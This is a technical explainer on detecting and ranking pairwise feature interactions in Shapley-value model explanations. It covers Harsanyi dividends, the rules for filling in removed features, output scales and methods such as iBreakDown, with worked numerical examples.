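# Finding and ranking pairwise feature interactions in Shapley-value explanations

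## Feature contributions and what it means for two features to interact

Shapley values explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each feature value in the input a number, called its contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley developed it in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

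Many models owe their accuracy to effects that features have only in combination. In a film review, for example, the words "not good" mean something that neither word means alone. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) give this example in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* and complain that the most popular explanation methods, including Shapley values, score features only one at a time. The contributions do include the combined effects, but nobody can tell from them alone which features combined or, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes, whether they reinforced or duplicated one another.

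### A prediction as a game

The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model that predicts apartment prices as an example. The model predicts €300,000 for one apartment, while its average prediction over all apartments in the data is €310,000. The apartment has an area of 50 m², is on the second floor, has a park nearby and doesn't allow cats. In one possible explanation, the park contributes €30,000, the area €10,000, the floor nothing and the cat ban minus €50,000. These contributions add up to minus €10,000, the difference between the apartment's predicted price and the average prediction.

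To get such numbers one needs to know what the model would predict if some of the feature values were unknown. Most models cannot run on an input with holes in it, so removing a feature means putting other values in its place and averaging the predictions. Remove the floor, for instance, by copying the floor of an apartment picked at random from the data: the prediction comes to €310,000. Replace the cat ban from the same random apartment as well and it comes to €320,000. For this one draw, then, the cat ban takes €10,000 off the price when the park and the area are already known. More draws give a steadier average. (Several rules for filling the holes are in use, and they can give different answers.)

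A set S of features whose values count as known is a coalition. The game v assigns a worth to every coalition:

v(S) = expected output when only the values in S are known − expected output when no value is known

So v of the empty set is 0, and v of the full set is the gap to be divided among the players, which are the feature values of this one input. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) sets up the game this way for classifiers and weights every possible value of a removed feature equally.

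The contribution of feature value i, in a model with n features, is its Shapley value in this game:

φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. If the features join one at a time in a random order, the weight in front is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 when it joins second after a particular feature, and 1/3 when it joins last. A feature value's contribution is therefore the average change it makes over all the orders in which the features could join.

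This formula is the only way of dividing v that satisfies four axioms, none of which concerns pairs. Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to v of the full set. Symmetry requires two feature values that make the same change to every coalition to get the same contribution. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature value that changes no coalition it joins. Additivity means that the contributions in a sum of two games are the sums of the contributions in each, so one can explain a random forest by explaining its trees separately and averaging the results. Shapley's own list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, had three axioms, and its efficiency axiom already contains the dummy axiom.

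Removing one feature at a time from the full input takes far less computation than going through all coalitions, and two general methods from 2008 did this. Štrumbelj and Kononenko object to these methods with the example 1 OR 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so by that test neither value affected the result, which is absurd. The expected result falls, to 3/4, only when both are hidden. In the game, each value is worth 1/4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 1/8.

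### The pair difference

Suppose a model has two features. For a certain input its expected output is 10 when neither value is known, 14 when only the first is known, 13 when only the second is known, and 20 when both are. The first value alone adds 4 and the second alone adds 3, so if they simply added up, the two together would bring the output to 17. It is 20. The surplus is the pair difference:

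20 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 3

The same 3 comes from looking at one feature at a time. The first value adds 4 when the second is unknown and 7 when it is known, while the second adds 3 when the first is unknown and 6 when it is known. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is known, and the pair difference measures how much that effect changes.

The Shapley contributions are 5.5 for the first value (the average of 4 and 7) and 4.5 for the second. Another model could add 5.5 for the first value and 4.5 for the second no matter what else is known.

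| Known values | Output with an interaction | Output without one |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 10 |
| first only | 14 | 15.5 |
| second only | 13 | 14.5 |
| both | 20 | 20 |
| pair difference | 3 | 0 |

The prediction, the average and both contributions are the same in the two columns, so someone who has only the explanation cannot tell which model produced it.

With more than two features, the other features form a context S, some known and some removed, and the pair difference in that context is

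v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

In this formula, v does not have to come from a prediction; *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) uses a target metric of choice as v. The pair difference can depend strongly on the context. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all three equal 1 in the input, and a removed feature counts as 0. The pair difference for the first two features is then 0 when the third is removed and 1 when it is known. With n features, each pair has 2^(n−2) contexts, or about 268 million for n = 30, so ranking pairs requires reducing each pair's differences to one interaction score.

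The pair difference gives the size and direction of two features' joint effect, but not the logic behind it. A negative value, for example, can mean that the features substitute for each other or that one cancels the other's effect. For 1 OR 1 the pair difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4, because either value makes the other superfluous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, an AND of two conditions at an input that meets the first and fails the second. The expected output is 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with only the first value known, 0 with only the second, and 0 with both. The pair difference is again 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4, but here the second value removes the first's effect.

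Statisticians define interaction slightly differently, for a whole function rather than for one input. Tsang and colleagues say two features interact in a function if it cannot be written as the sum of one part that ignores the first feature and another that ignores the second. By this definition, the features in sin(x₁ + x₂) interact even though the function contains no product. For most purposes the two definitions agree, but they can differ at particular inputs. For a model containing the term c·x₁·x₂, with the two features independent and each removed value filled in from the data, Oh gives the term's expected joint effect as c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the features' averages. This effect is zero at any input where either feature equals its average, even though the model still contains the product. If one feature is above its average and the other below, a negative c produces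 a positive pair difference. A pair found for one prediction may therefore be missing, or have the opposite sign, for another.

### In the model or in the world

A pair difference describes a fitted model. The same two quantities may interact in the model but not in the process that generated the data, or the reverse.

According to *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026), almost any pair of features will show at least a slight interaction in a fitted model, even when the data contain no interactions, because the model picks up noise along with the signal. Oh scored pairs twice, first using a known function as the model and then using models fitted to noisy samples of that function. When the function was purely additive, using it as the model gave every pair a score of zero. Random forests fitted to its samples gave some pairs spurious scores of about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations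 of the output, depending on the scoring method, and neural networks gave scores of 0.01 to 0.02. These effects are small, but they will fill the top of a ranking if no pair interacts strongly.

They are not always small either. Gao and Sun trained two models of the same kind on separate parts of a French motor insurance data set. Vehicle age and vehicle brand formed the strongest pair in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth in the first model, but the second reproduced only 3% of that pattern. The fifth pair is close to worthless as a claim about insurance, but it correctly describes how the first model makes its predictions, and someone auditing that model would want to know about it.

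Conversely, some models cannot represent an interaction that the data contain. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses an outcome that depends on whether the product of two features exceeds a threshold, which a decision tree can learn but no linear model can represent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already observed the effect on contributions. Their logistic regression could not learn an exclusive-or, and its explanation gave no feature value significant influence, whereas the explanation of a support vector machine that had overfitted random data attributed influence to many feature values. They counted both explanations as successes because the purpose was to reveal what a model had learned, whether right or wrong. Pairwise interactions computed from the same game also describe only what the model has learned, so a claim about the world needs evidence from outside the game.

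### From 2009 to SHAP

This line of work began with interactions. In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009) explained a classification by observing how it changed across all subsets of the feature values. They retrained the classifier without certain features to learn what it would do in their absence, but 20 features have more than a million subsets.

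In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko made contributions practical to compute by filling in values for missing features instead of retraining the model, and by estimating the contributions through sampling. They also proved that these contributions are the Shapley values of the resulting game. To estimate the contribution of feature i's value, they draw a random order of the features and a random second input. They then build a hybrid input in which features before i in the order keep their values from the input being explained, and features after i take their values from the second input. They run the model on this hybrid twice, once with i's original value and once with its value from the second input, and record the change in the output. The average of many such changes is an unbiased estimate of the contribution.

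The number of samples a feature needs depends on how much the sampled changes in the prediction vary, not on the number of features. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature bring 99% of the estimates to within 0.01 of the exact contribution. On synthetic data, around a thousand gave a reasonably low error. Most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop of the time, but on a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted model took over an hour.

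In their conclusion, the two authors wrote that the contributions already reflected the interactions, and that they intended to find out whether one could also efficiently "highlight (at least) the most important individual interactions". They offered no method for doing this.

Contributions of this kind became common through SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that its effect grows or stays the same in every coalition. They also introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates all contributions at once with a weighted regression and needs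 fewer runs of the model than sampling each feature separately. Oh counts SHAP among the most widely used methods for explaining individual predictions. Its basic output is still one number per feature, so the gap from 2010 remained.

### The size of the task

The remaining task is to take one prediction and produce a short, defensible list of feature pairs. For each pair on the list, the presenter should be able to point to model outputs that show the joint effect. They should also be able to explain why the omitted pairs are weaker.

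A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 435 pairs for 30 features, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. With 1,000 features, evaluating each pair in only one context, with all other features removed, still takes 500,501 values of the game: one for the empty coalition, one for each feature and one for each pair. If each value is an average over 100 filled-in inputs, the model has to run about 50 million times to explain one prediction, and the person reading the explanation will look at perhaps ten pairs.

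## How interactions are divided among the contributions

The Shapley formula averages the changes a feature value makes to the coalitions it joins, which makes it hard to see how it divides joint effects among the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from the interactions, divided those among the features, and then proved that the resulting contributions are the Shapley value.

### Dividends

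Suppose every set W of feature values adds an amount of its own, I(W), as soon as all its members are known. The worth of a coalition is then the total of what its subsets add:

v(S) = sum over all W inside S of I(W)

The empty set adds nothing. Game theorists call I(W) the Harsanyi dividend of W, after the economist John Harsanyi.

This equation assumes nothing about the model, because one can solve it for any game by starting with the smallest sets. A single feature's dividend is its worth on its own, I({i}) = v({i}). For a pair, subtract the two single dividends from the pair's worth:

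I({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j})

For three features, subtract the three single dividends and the three pair dividends from the worth of the three together, and so on up to the full set. Each step has exactly one unknown, so the dividends always exist and there is only one set of them. Substituting the earlier steps into the later ones gives a direct formula:

I(S) = sum over all W inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |W|) × v(W)

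For three features this comes to v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}).

A pair's dividend is therefore its pair difference when every other feature is removed. In a larger context S, the pair difference also includes the dividends of larger sets. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, proves that the pair difference in S equals the sum of the dividends of all sets consisting of i, j and zero or more members of S. In the three-feature product from the previous section, for example, only the set of all three features has a nonzero dividend, so the first two features have a nonzero pair difference only when the third is known.

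### Why equal shares give the Shapley value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko divide each dividend equally among the members of its set. Their reason is that the interaction would not exist if any member were missing, so all members are equally responsible for it. A feature value's contribution is the sum of its shares:

φ(i) = sum over all W containing i of I(W) / |W|

The two-feature example in the previous section had expected outputs of 10, 14, 13 and 20, so its single dividends are 4 and 3 and its joint dividend is 3. Each feature receives its single dividend plus half of the joint dividend. The contributions are therefore 5.5 and 4.5, the same as those from the Shapley formula.

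To see why this always works, let the features join one at a time in a random order. When a feature joins, v changes by the sum of the dividends of all the sets it completes, so the whole dividend of a set W goes to whichever member joins last. Each member of W is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets I(W)/|W|.

The proof in the 2010 paper is more laborious, but it shows where the Shapley weights come from. Take a coalition S of s features that does not include i, and let k = n − s − 1 be the number of other features outside S. The term v(S with i) occurs in the dividend of every set that contains S and i, with alternating signs, and each of these dividends is divided by the size of its set. Altogether the term has the coefficient

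1/(s + 1) − k/(s + 2) + [k(k − 1)/2]/(s + 3) − …

This series equals the integral of x^s × (1 − x)^k from 0 to 1, which is s! × k!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula. With three features, for example, the weight for a feature that joins first is 1 − 2/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

The axioms also imply that each dividend is split equally among the members of its coalition. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) uses the fact that any game breaks up in exactly one way into unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a certain set W and 0 otherwise. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) applies the axioms to one such game. Players outside W change nothing and get zero, while the members of W are interchangeable and must share the 1 equally. Additivity extends this split to all the dividends of any game.

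Equal shares are only one way to divide the dividends. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) allow each set's dividend to be split among its members in any nonnegative proportions that sum to one. The resulting contributions still add up to v of the full set, but they are the Shapley values only if every split is equal. They doubt that the Shapley axioms do much to justify the equal split for explaining models, since efficiency is the only axiom that ties the numbers to the prediction. For finding interactions, the proportions matter less than the splitting itself, because any such rule adds a pair's dividend to the scores of single features, where it can no longer be distinguished from the rest.

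### OR, AND and exclusive-or

Three logical functions show how the composition of a contribution can vary. Each has two inputs, and an unknown input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. OR at (1,1) is the example from the previous section, and the same method applies to AND at (1,1) and exclusive-or (XOR) at (1,0).

| | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,1) | XOR at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither known | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
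| Expected output, one known | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single dividend, each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Joint dividend | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Contribution, each | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

OR and AND have the same single dividends, but the joint dividend subtracts 1/8 from each contribution in OR and adds 1/8 to each in AND. In XOR, knowing one input doesn't help predict the result, so both contributions come entirely from the interaction.

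The table also shows why the older methods that remove one feature at a time from the full input go wrong. Removing a feature removes the whole dividend of every set it belongs to, so its score includes all of each dividend instead of a share. For OR, each feature scores 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. For AND, each feature scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the two scores add up to 1, although the prediction is 3/4 above the average. For XOR, the scores add up to twice the difference between the prediction and the average.

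### What contributions leave open

With two features, contributions cannot show whether the features interacted, and with three, they also cannot show which ones did. All four games below have the same contributions.

| Single dividends | Joint dividends | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | none | 2, 2, 2 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 4 for features 1 and 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 for each of the three pairs | 2, 2, 2 |
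| 0, 0, 0 | 6 for all three features together | 2, 2, 2 |

The pair of features 1 and 2 is by far the strongest in the second game, is tied with two others in the third, and has no dividend in the first or the last. The right-hand column is therefore not enough to rank the pairs. In general, a game on n features has 2^n − 1 dividends, but the explanation has only n numbers. With three features there are seven dividends and three numbers, and with 30 features there are over a billion dividends and 30 numbers.

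Comparing explanations of one model across many inputs can show that a feature interacts with others, but may not show which ones. If replacements for removed values are drawn from the data independently of the known values, a feature in an additive model makes the same contribution wherever it has the same value. So if a feature's contribution varies among inputs where its value is the same, it must interact with at least one other feature. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, found such variation in a model that predicts bicycle rentals, but the contributions alone did not show its source. After separating the dividends, they found that whether it was a working day had no effect by itself but a strong effect in combination with the hour. On working days, people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night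 and around noon.

Averaging over inputs can hide even this variation. Users of SHAP often rank features by the average size of their contributions. Hiabu and colleagues did so for a model of the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄, and x₁ and x₃ came out equally important, even though x₃ takes part in every interaction and x₁ in none.

### Taking out the single dividends

One more number per feature separates the interactions from the rest. A feature's single dividend is v({i}), its worth when nothing else is known, and this takes only one further value of the game. Subtract it from the contribution:

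φ(i) − v({i}) = the feature's shares in all dividends of two or more features

This remainder is −1/8 for each feature in OR, 1/8 in AND and 1/4 in XOR. In the last table, it is zero for every feature in the additive game. In the game with a single strong pair, it is 2 for features 1 and 2 and 0 for feature 3, which points to the right pair. But it is 2 for every feature in both the game with three equal pairs and the game with only a three-way effect, so it does not distinguish those two games.

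Hiabu and colleagues show that if removed values come from the data in the way just described, v({i}) is the height of the feature's partial dependence plot (a standard chart of the average prediction as one feature varies) minus the overall average prediction. Many analysts therefore already have it. Hiabu and colleagues also read the dividends as a decomposition of the model into functions of one feature, of two features and so on. Each feature's contribution is its one-feature term, plus half of each two-feature term that includes it, a third of each such three-feature term and so on. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) computes the contributions from such a decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that the decomposition corresponds one-to-one to the way of defining the game, so a different removal rule can give the same model different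 dividends.

A contribution of zero can be especially misleading because it can hide an interaction that the remainder reveals. Hiabu and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.7, the first feature's contribution is exactly 0, and a reader would conclude that the feature did not matter. However, its single dividend is 0.4, which is cancelled by −0.4, its half of the joint dividend of −0.8. Subtracting the single dividend from the contribution leaves a remainder of −0.4, the feature's share of the interaction.

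However, the remainder is also a sum, and its parts can cancel. If feature 1 has a joint dividend of 2 with feature 2 and −2 with feature 3, its shares of those dividends are 1 and −1. Its remainder is therefore zero, even though feature 1 belongs to the two strongest pairs.

With four features, this can happen to all of them at once. Fried gives a game that can be written as the model (a − d) × (b − c), with all four inputs equal to 1 and removed inputs counting as 0. The output is 0 when all four inputs are known, when none is known, and when only one is known. But it is 1 when only a and b are known, and −1 when only a and c are known. The pairs ab and cd have dividends of 1, the pairs ac and bd have dividends of −1, and each feature belongs to one pair of each kind. Every contribution and every remainder is therefore 0, so an explanation that listed both would look like that of a model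 that ignores its input.

Changing the weights in the average doesn't help either. Fried considers all semivalues, a family of scores that average a feature's changes with weights depending only on the size of the coalition it joins. The Shapley value belongs to this family, and so does the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. All of them are zero for all four features in this game. Even taken together, the semivalues reveal only the total of each feature's dividends at each size of set. For three features these totals are enough to work out every dividend, but for four they supply 13 independent numbers where the game has 15, and for ten features 91 where it has 1,023. (Fried credits the discovery of this blind spot to Kleinberg and Weiss in 1985 and to Amer, Derks and Giménez in 2003.)

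Interactions in a trained model seldom cancel as neatly as they do in (a − d) × (b − c), but even partial cancellation can mislead someone who uses the remainders to decide which features to check for interaction partners. Although a large remainder proves that a feature interacts, a small one is only weak evidence that it does not.

### Adding the features in one order

Some explanations avoid averaging over orders. The Break Down method, published by Staniak and Biecek in 2018, adds the features in a single order and shows the change at each step. This is easy to follow, but the entire dividend of a pair goes to whichever feature comes later. For AND, the first feature gets 1/4 and the second gets 1/2, which is its own 1/4 plus the joint 1/4. Reversing the order swaps these values. For OR, the steps are 1/4 and 0, and for XOR they are 0 and 1/2.

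Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show how confusing this can be in practice. Their random forest gives a two-year-old boy travelling second class on the Titanic a 96.4% chance of survival. These are the steps in two orders, in percentage points:

| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |

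Travelling second class lowers the boy's prediction by 6.6 points when his age is unknown, presumably because most second-class passengers were adults, but raises it by 48 points once the model has his age. The two orders differ only in which of these two neighbouring features comes first, so subtracting a feature's contribution when it comes first from its contribution when it comes second gives a pair difference. This is 54.6 points whether calculated for class (48 + 6.6) or age (81.2 − 26.6), and it is the joint effect of age and class when sex is known.

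Two well-chosen orders thus expose a pair, but with many features there are far too many orders to compare. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore propose a method, iBreakDown, that lists pairs beside single features:

1. Compute the single dividend of every feature and the joint dividend of every pair.
2. Sort all of these together by absolute size.
3. Go down the sorted list and accept each feature or pair unless one of its features is already in the explanation.
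4. Add the accepted items to the coalition in that order and report the change at each step.

For the boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown reports age and class as one item with a contribution of 53.5 points. This is close to what Štrumbelj and Kononenko hoped for in 2010, a short explanation that lists the important interactions alongside the single effects.

The method has several weaknesses as a way of ranking pairs. A pair is listed only if its joint dividend outranks the single dividends of both its members. In the two-feature example with dividends of 4, 3 and 3, the first feature enters alone, which excludes the pair. The list then shows 4 and 6, with no sign of an interaction. Since no feature may appear twice, a feature with two strong partners can appear with only one of them. The method also evaluates pairs only with all other features removed, so it would miss an effect that appears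 when a third feature is known.

The number the method reports for a pair, such as the 53.5 points for age and class, includes the two features' separate effects as well as their joint effect. Gosiewska and Biecek name this as something to improve. The contributions also still depend on the order of the features. The three features together raise the prediction by 55.6 points, so the boy's sex contributes about +2 points when it comes after the pair, compared with −19 when it comes first.

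They ran iBreakDown on 28 classification data sets to find out how often interactions occur. They trained four models on each data set and explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in all. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their own tables add up to 2,036 explanations with at least one interaction, or 36%. The share was 51% for random forests, 46% for boosted trees of depth 3, and 33% for boosted trees of depth 2.

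It was also 15% for boosted trees of depth 1, which the paper treats as additive and which should therefore show no interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. That is very unlikely, because their algorithm replaces values without regard to correlation, which makes every joint dividend exactly zero for a model whose output is a plain sum. A likelier cause is the scale of the output. A boosted classifier usually adds up its trees on the log-odds scale and then converts the sum into a probability. This conversion is nonlinear, so the same step in log-odds changes the probability more near 50% than near 0 or 100%. If the benchmark explained probabilities, as the Titanic example does, two features that never share a tree would still show a joint effect. Explaining the log-odds instead would remove it.

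## Choosing how removed features are filled in

The rule for filling in removed features can make two features appear to interact in a model that only adds them up, and so can the output scale. Changing the rule can also erase a joint effect or reverse its sign. Anyone ranking pairs therefore has to choose the rule and the output scale before choosing a score.

### Four removal rules

Suppose a model uses a person's age and height, and the input is a five-year-old who is 110 cm tall. There are four common ways to remove the height:

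- A fixed baseline puts in the same preset value every time, such as 0 or the average height in the data.
- Background data supply the heights of randomly chosen people of any age to average over, as in the apartment example in the first section. Most papers call this rule interventional or marginal.
- A conditional distribution also supplies heights to average over, but only in the proportions found among five-year-olds.
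- Training counts work only for decision trees, which store how many training examples went down each branch. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the input's own branch. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their counts. The usual name for this rule is path-dependent.

Some of these rules give the same game when the features are independent, though most real features are not. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves this for background and conditional filling. If the model is also linear in each feature taken separately, a baseline at the features' averages gives that game too. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), path-dependent filling also matches background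 filling when the features are independent.

### A product with three baselines

Take the model f = x₁x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂). The output is x₁x₂ with both values known, x₁b₂ or b₁x₂ with one known, and b₁b₂ with neither, so the pair difference is

x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

For the input (3, 2), three baselines give three different answers:

| Baseline | Neither known | First only | Second only | Both known | Pair difference |
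|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, removing the second feature replaces a 2 with a 2, so its measured interaction with every other feature is zero, whatever the model. The same problem arises with yes/no features coded as 1 and 0. If the baseline is 0, no pair that includes a "no" can appear in the list, even if the absence of two things together strongly affects the model's output.

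Background filling averages over many baselines. If the data consist of the three baselines in the table, the pair difference is the average of 6, 2 and 0, or about 2.67. This exceeds the 2 from the average baseline (1, 1) because the two features rise and fall together in these data. Fumagalli and colleagues derive that, in general, background filling gives (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) plus the covariance of the two features. The formula in the first section has no covariance term because it assumes independent features. With dependent features, a product can have a nonzero pair difference even at an input where both features equal their averages.

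### An additive model with correlated features

Now take the model f = x₁ + x₂, which contains no interaction. Let both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and let the input be (1, 1). If only the first value is known, conditional filling expects the second to be 0.8, so the expected output is 1.8. The same holds the other way round. The output is 2 with both known, and the expected output is 0 with neither, so the pair difference is

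2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6

Background filling does not use the correlation, so the missing value has an expected value of 0. The pair difference is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

The −1.6 correctly measures redundancy, because once one value is known, the other adds little information about the output. But this redundancy is in the data, not the model, and it can push the model's real interactions down a ranking. Suppose the model also contains a product of two further features, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄, where x₃ and x₄ are independent of everything else and all four values are 1. Under conditional filling, the pair of x₁ and x₂ ranks first by absolute value with −1.6, ahead of x₃ and x₄ with 1. Under background filling, only x₃ and x₄ have a nonzero pair difference.

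Conditional filling can even give a nonzero difference to a pair that includes a feature the model doesn't use. If the model is f = x₁ and the data are the same, the expected output is 1 with the first value known and 0.8 with only the second known, so the pair difference is 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect on single-feature contributions in a linear model that predicted five-year mortality. They had left body mass index out of the model, but conditional filling still gave it a contribution because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They point out that this can help reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

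Redundancy can't be recognised by a negative sign alone, because the sign depends on the input. For f = x₁ + x₂, the pair difference under conditional filling is −0.8(x₁ + x₂), which is −1.6 at (1, 1) but +1.6 at (−1, −1). *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) therefore separates redundancy from synergy over the whole data set. It computes the covariance between a pair's joint dividend and the model's output, and calls the interaction redundant if the covariance is negative. In this example the covariance is −2.88, so the interaction is redundant. This test can't be done from a single explanation, because the covariance is computed across many inputs.

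### Two trees with the same predictions

Path-dependent filling has a different problem, which Filom and colleagues demonstrate with a function of two features. Its output is 2.03 whenever x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, the output is 1 if x₁ is negative and 2 if x₁ is positive. One tree computes this by splitting on x₂ first, and another by splitting on x₁ first. The training data fall into four groups:

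| | x₁ negative | x₁ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ positive | 27% | 39% |
| x₂ negative | 33% | 1% |

Consider an input with x₁ negative and x₂ positive. The output is 1, and the average output is 1.74. From these numbers one can work out the pair difference under each rule (for the conditional row, assume that only the signs of the features carry information):

| Removal rule | Expected output, only x₁ known | Expected output, only x₂ known | Pair difference |
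|---|---|---|---|
| path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.20 |
| path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.23 |
| background data | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.01 |
| conditional distribution | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.42 |

Each tree takes one of its two expected outputs from the background row and the other from the conditional row. In the tree that splits on x₂ first, removing x₁ means averaging the two branches below "x₂ positive", weighted by counts that include only training examples where x₂ is positive. Removing x₂ means averaging the two branches at the top of the tree, where the counts include all the training data regardless of x₁. In the other tree, the two features swap roles. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) also attributes the flaw to this implicit assumption that the feature at a split is independent of the remaining ones.

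The two trees also rank the contributions of x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders for this input. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the usual training criteria hardly favour either tree, which makes it nearly a matter of chance which one a user ends up explaining. More training data would not help, since the counts would only settle more precisely on the same mixture of rules. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves the inconsistency with another pair of equivalent trees. Path-dependent filling is nevertheless the most widely used rule for tree models, according to Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, because it needs no background data and is fast to compute. (A later section covers the algorithms.)

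### Log-odds or probability

The output scale matters even with a fixed baseline and independent features. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are −4 at the baseline and each of two features adds 2. The log-odds are then −4, −2, −2 and 0, and the pair difference is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 50%, and their pair difference is

0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28

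This number depends on where the log-odds start:

| Log-odds at the baseline | Probability, neither known | One known | Both known | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

A third feature that adds 4 to the log-odds would move the pair from the top row to the bottom one. Measured in probabilities, the pair would look like a synergy when this feature is absent and a redundancy when it is present, although the classifier only adds up three numbers.

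Log-odds are the better scale for finding which features such a classifier combines. Probabilities are reasonable when people act on them directly, for example when a lender multiplies the probability of default by the size of the loan. A joint effect of 28 percentage points then changes the lender's expected loss, whatever its source. Oh explains probabilities for classifiers. The scale also limits the choice of removal rule. Path-dependent filling works on the sum of the trees' outputs, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) has to switch to background data, one row at a time, to explain a nonlinear transformation of that sum, such as a probability.

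Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, argue for a third scale, the logarithm of the averaged class probability. They define non-interaction differently, as independence between two features within every class, and conclude that raw probabilities and log-odds do not in general give such features a joint effect of zero. Their own scale still leaves a term that measures how much more often the two values occur together than independence would predict. They remove this term by drawing the two replacement values separately.

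### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe background filling as true to the model and conditional filling as true to the data. Others had argued that one of the two is right in general, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend background filling for almost all purposes because conditional filling confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional filling, at least in risk management, because background filling runs the model on inputs that never occur.

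Background filling can easily produce such inputs, for example by giving the five-year-old a height of 190 cm. In the two-tree example, when both features are negative and only x₁ is replaced, 40% of the draws make x₁ positive while x₂ stays negative, a combination found in only 1% of the training data. Training doesn't ensure that a model's predictions are reasonable for such inputs.

This is worse for pairs than for single features, because a pair difference always uses outputs in which one of the two values is known and the other has been replaced. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, both standard normal. The models x₁² and x₁x₂ make the same prediction for every input that can occur. At the input (2, 2), background filling gives a pair difference of 0 for x₁² and 5 for x₁x₂, while conditional filling gives −3 for both. People who care only about realistic inputs will find the difference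 between 0 and 5 meaningless. Defenders of background filling will reply that these are two different models, and that the difference will matter as soon as one copy is recorded wrongly.

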